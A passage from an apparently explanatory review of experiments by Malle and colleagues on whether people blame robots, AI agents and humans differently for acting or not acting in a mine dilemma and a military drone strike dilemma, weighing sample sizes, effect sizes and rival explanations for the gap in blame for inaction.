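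Malle also counted how many participants mentioned the difficulty of the decision in their explanations. In nine studies, no more than a quarter of any group did. Thinking about the difficulty may have influenced more people than mentioned it, but it was evidently not foremost in most participants' minds.

In research that Malle presents in the same slides, 510 people each rated the mental capacities of one of 24 real robots. The more humanlike a robot looked, the more capable of feeling people judged it to be (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match). If people excuse agents whose feelings they can imagine, they should therefore excuse a humanlike robot more readily than a mechanical one. The first picture experiment found weak evidence of this difference, but the second did not replicate it.

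### A drone pilot with orders

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) moved the comparison from a mining dilemma to a military one, in three survey experiments with 720, 549 and 556 participants. In the story, an Air Force pilot remotely flies a military drone over a terrorist compound. Two suicide bombers are about to leave for a crowded area, where they will very probably kill dozens of civilians. A missile would almost certainly stop them, and military lawyers and commanders have approved the strike. Then the pilot notices a child playing within the blast radius, and a computer simulation puts the risk of killing the child at 80%. The pilot either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Other participants read the same story with a fully autonomous drone or an "AI decision agent" in place of the pilot.

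In the first experiment, 27.5% of those who read about the AI rejected it as a moral agent, compared with 48.6% of those who read about the drone. In the 2016 experiment with pictures, the AI was the machine that more people refused to blame. The label "AI" therefore does not by itself make people reject a machine as a moral agent, and they may react more to other details about the machine in the story or picture.

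The remaining participants said what the agent should do, which measures a norm more directly than the 2015 question about permissibility. More than 80% said the agent should launch the missile, and they applied this norm equally to the pilot, the drone and the AI.

Participants blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it (d = 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second), as one would expect, since they thought he should launch. But they blamed the drone and the AI about equally for either decision, although they thought the machines should launch too. Each group in these comparisons had between 66 and 104 people, so a difference of this size is unlikely to have appeared twice by chance.

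For the human, this is nearly the reverse of the mine dilemma. Cancelling the strike counts as inaction in the drone story, because it spares one person and leaves many others in danger. People judged the repairman leniently for inaction but judged the pilot harshly. If imagining a person's reluctance to kill were enough to excuse him, they should have excused the pilot too, since his missile would probably have killed a child.

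Malle infers that the reversal comes from a difference in justification, because people applied the same norms to all three agents, the outcomes were the same, and every decision was deliberate. A pilot who launches does what his superiors approved, while one who cancels goes against them. In his account, people see the machines as less a part of the military hierarchy, so approval from above does less to justify a machine's launch or condemn its refusal.

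The written explanations partly support him. The share of participants who mentioned the chain of command reached 37.5% for the pilot in the first experiment and 35.6% in the second, but it never rose much above 20% for the machines.

The third experiment tested the idea by changing the orders. In the new version, the pilot checks again with the lawyers and commanders, who say that they could support either option and leave the decision to him. The difference in blame between cancelling and launching fell from more than 20 points to 8.5, as the experimenters had predicted. The statistical evidence was borderline (p = .07), but this is a better test than counting remarks because the experimenters changed the supposed cause.

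The hypothesis about hard decisions does not easily explain the remaining 8.5 points. With his orders set aside, the pilot had only the horror of killing a child to consider, and people still did not blame him less for cancelling. They may have felt more strongly about the dozens of civilians than about the child.

The mine and drone experiments therefore support a broader claim, that people find justifications for humans that they do not find for machines. This claim is harder to refute, because it fits whether humans get less blame for inaction or more, as long as somebody can think of a suitable justification afterwards. Researchers can test it only by naming the justification in advance and then adding or removing it.

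### A robot that struggles

Malle's group tested this explanation in the mine dilemma by describing what people supposedly fail to imagine, a robot that struggles "with the difficult decision" as time runs short. According to Malle, the difference between how people judged robots and humans for not acting then had an effect size (d) of 0.25 instead of 0.60.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the slides don't include the number of participants or a test of the change, and a drop of 0.35 is weaker evidence than it looks. If separate participants judged inaction in four conditions (an ordinary robot, a struggling robot, and a human comparison for each), each condition would need about 125 people for a drop of that size just to reach significance, which is more than most of the experiments by Malle's group had.

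The starting inaction gap of 0.60 is also at the high end of what the group has found. Komatsu and colleagues found smaller gaps with an ordinary robot, and their American figure of 0.24 is almost the same as the struggling robot's 0.25. A new experiment with the ordinary robot might also have produced a gap below 0.60.

Even if the drop is real, it could have several causes. A robot that struggles may seem to have feelings, which is what Malle had in mind. It may also seem to think harder or to have too little time to finish its calculations. People could excuse it for any of these reasons without imagining what it is like to be the robot. A version in which the robot runs out of computing time, with no mention of a struggle, would help separate these explanations.

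### Thirteen studies together

*People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma*, published in *Cognition* in 2025, brings together the work on the mine dilemma. It reports 13 studies with 7,670 participants. Malle, Scheutz and Cusimano wrote it with four colleagues, including Voiklis and Komatsu from the earlier papers.

The researchers asked about both norms and blame, and varied the circumstances that might make people judge a robot and a human alike or differently: whether the single death was a side effect or the means of saving the others, how prominent the story made the victim or the outcome, whether participants were Japanese or American, and whether the researchers encouraged empathy.

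People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, which substantially corrects the claim in the subtitle of the group's 2015 paper.

In the 2025 paper, the only robust difference in blame is that people blame humans less than robots for inaction. The difference in blame for action, which made up most of the human-robot asymmetry in some of the 2016 data, was not robust.

Even the inaction gap disappeared in the means-end version of the dilemma, which Scheutz and Malle tested with 199 participants. In this version, the four miners survive because the train hits a single miner and slows down. His death is the means of saving them, whereas in a side-effect version he happens to be on the track to which the train is diverted. Participants gave 41.6 points of blame for action and 21.5 for inaction, and it made no difference whether the agent was a man or a robot.

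The hypothesis about hard decisions seems to predict the opposite. Using a man as a brake should feel even worse than diverting a train onto his track, so people should have more sympathy for a repairman who refuses, and the inaction gap should grow. Perhaps the wording made the prohibition on killing so obvious that people accepted it as a reason for the robot too. But with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of d = 0.30. It also changed two things at once, because the new text says the four miners "can be saved". Scheutz and Malle acknowledge this, and add that people could read the story in the second 2015 experiment either way.

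Another result from the same experiment suggests that people sympathize less with the human after judging a robot. Of the participants who judged the human first, 14% called his inaction wrong, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people find doing nothing acceptable for a machine and then expect a human to do better. If so, people may excuse the repairman only when nothing prompts them to compare him with anyone else.

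In 2021, Scheutz and Malle wrote that justifications "best explained" the difference between humans and machines. Four years later, the larger group still offered the difficulty of the human's decision as a possible reason for the inaction gap, but called its evidence mixed. That assessment seems right. The hypothesis correctly places the difference in judgments of inaction and does not assume that people apply different norms to humans and robots, but experiments that directly tried to create or remove the excuse have not established whether it explains the gap.

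The hypothesis could still be right despite the mixed evidence, because small effects make it very hard to test. Researchers need about 175 people in each group to detect an inaction gap of d = 0.30 four times out of five. Testing whether empathy halves that gap takes about 1,400 people in each of four groups, or some 5,600 in a single experiment, which is nearly three-quarters of the number who took part in all 13 studies. Experiments of ordinary size that do find such an effect will tend to overestimate it.

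### Other explanations

Some of the extra blame for robots may have little to do with the difficulty of killing. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) describes an experiment in which a human or a robot only advised someone else to act or not to act. People blamed the human adviser about equally for recommending action (3.3 points) and inaction (3.4). They blamed the robot more in both cases, giving it 4.2 points for recommending action and 5.3 for inaction.

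The difference in blame between the robot and human advisers was clear for inaction (d = 0.56) but uncertain for action (d = 0.26, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.58). An adviser does not have to kill anyone, so the human should have needed less of an excuse, but the inaction gap was as large as in most of the mine experiments. The human also got no less blame for recommending inaction than for recommending action, so there is no sign that people specially excused the human's inaction, though they may imagine that even telling someone else to kill is hard. The evidence that the two gaps differed was inconclusive, so a simpler explanation is also possible, that people dislike moral advice from robots.

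Another possible explanation is that people focus on outcomes when they judge machines and more on intentions when they judge humans. Researchers drew this conclusion from more than 80 randomised experiments, described in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. This difference would explain why a robot that lets four people die gets more blame than a human who does the same.

But outcomes cannot be all that matters. In the experiment that Komatsu and colleagues ran in both countries, participants blamed the robot much more for killing one miner than for letting four die. If they had judged it only by the number of deaths, they would have blamed it more for letting the four die. In the drone experiments, people likewise blamed the machines no more for endangering dozens of civilians than for endangering a child. People may still give outcomes somewhat more weight for a machine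 than for a human, which would be enough to produce a small inaction gap.

Malle's account conflicts more directly with the finding that perceived agency, but not perceived feeling, makes people judge a machine more like a human. If that finding holds in the mine dilemma, a robot that struggles should benefit from seeming thoughtful, and its distress should make no difference. Under Malle's hypothesis, the experience of making the decision should matter most. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by comparing a robot that deliberates calmly with one that is distressed but deliberates no further.

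People may also be thinking of the programmers when they judge the robot. A repairman has seconds to decide whether to kill someone, while a programmer can work out months earlier what a robot should do about a runaway train. Someone who sees the robot's inaction as the programmer's decision has no reason to make allowances for panic or reluctance. Komatsu and colleagues still found an inaction gap after excluding people who said outright that the programmers were to blame, so this explanation cannot apply only to them. It could apply to people who blame the robot while thinking of its design, just as people who think a robot lacks discretion could see its inaction as a malfunction.

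In experiments on end-of-life care with 5,837 participants, people viewed an AI less favourably than a human doctor in some decisions about ending treatment, partly because they thought the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. Doubts about competence would fit the results of the mine dilemma if people think the robot fails to act because it cannot work out what to do. They fit less well with Komatsu and colleagues' finding that robots and humans received similar blame for acting, since people should not trust an incompetent robot to kill someone either.

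Poor explainability is more a version of Malle's account than a rival to it. A robot that cannot explain why it left the train alone gives people no justification to consider, whether or not they could have imagined one themselves. Scheutz and Malle conclude that artificial agents will have to state their justifications explicitly for people to understand and accept their decisions. Malle and Elizabeth Phillips continued this work in a 2025 paper on how justifications can repair trust in a robot even when people disagree with it morally. However, a robot's stated reasons could restore trust without closing the inaction gap in blame.
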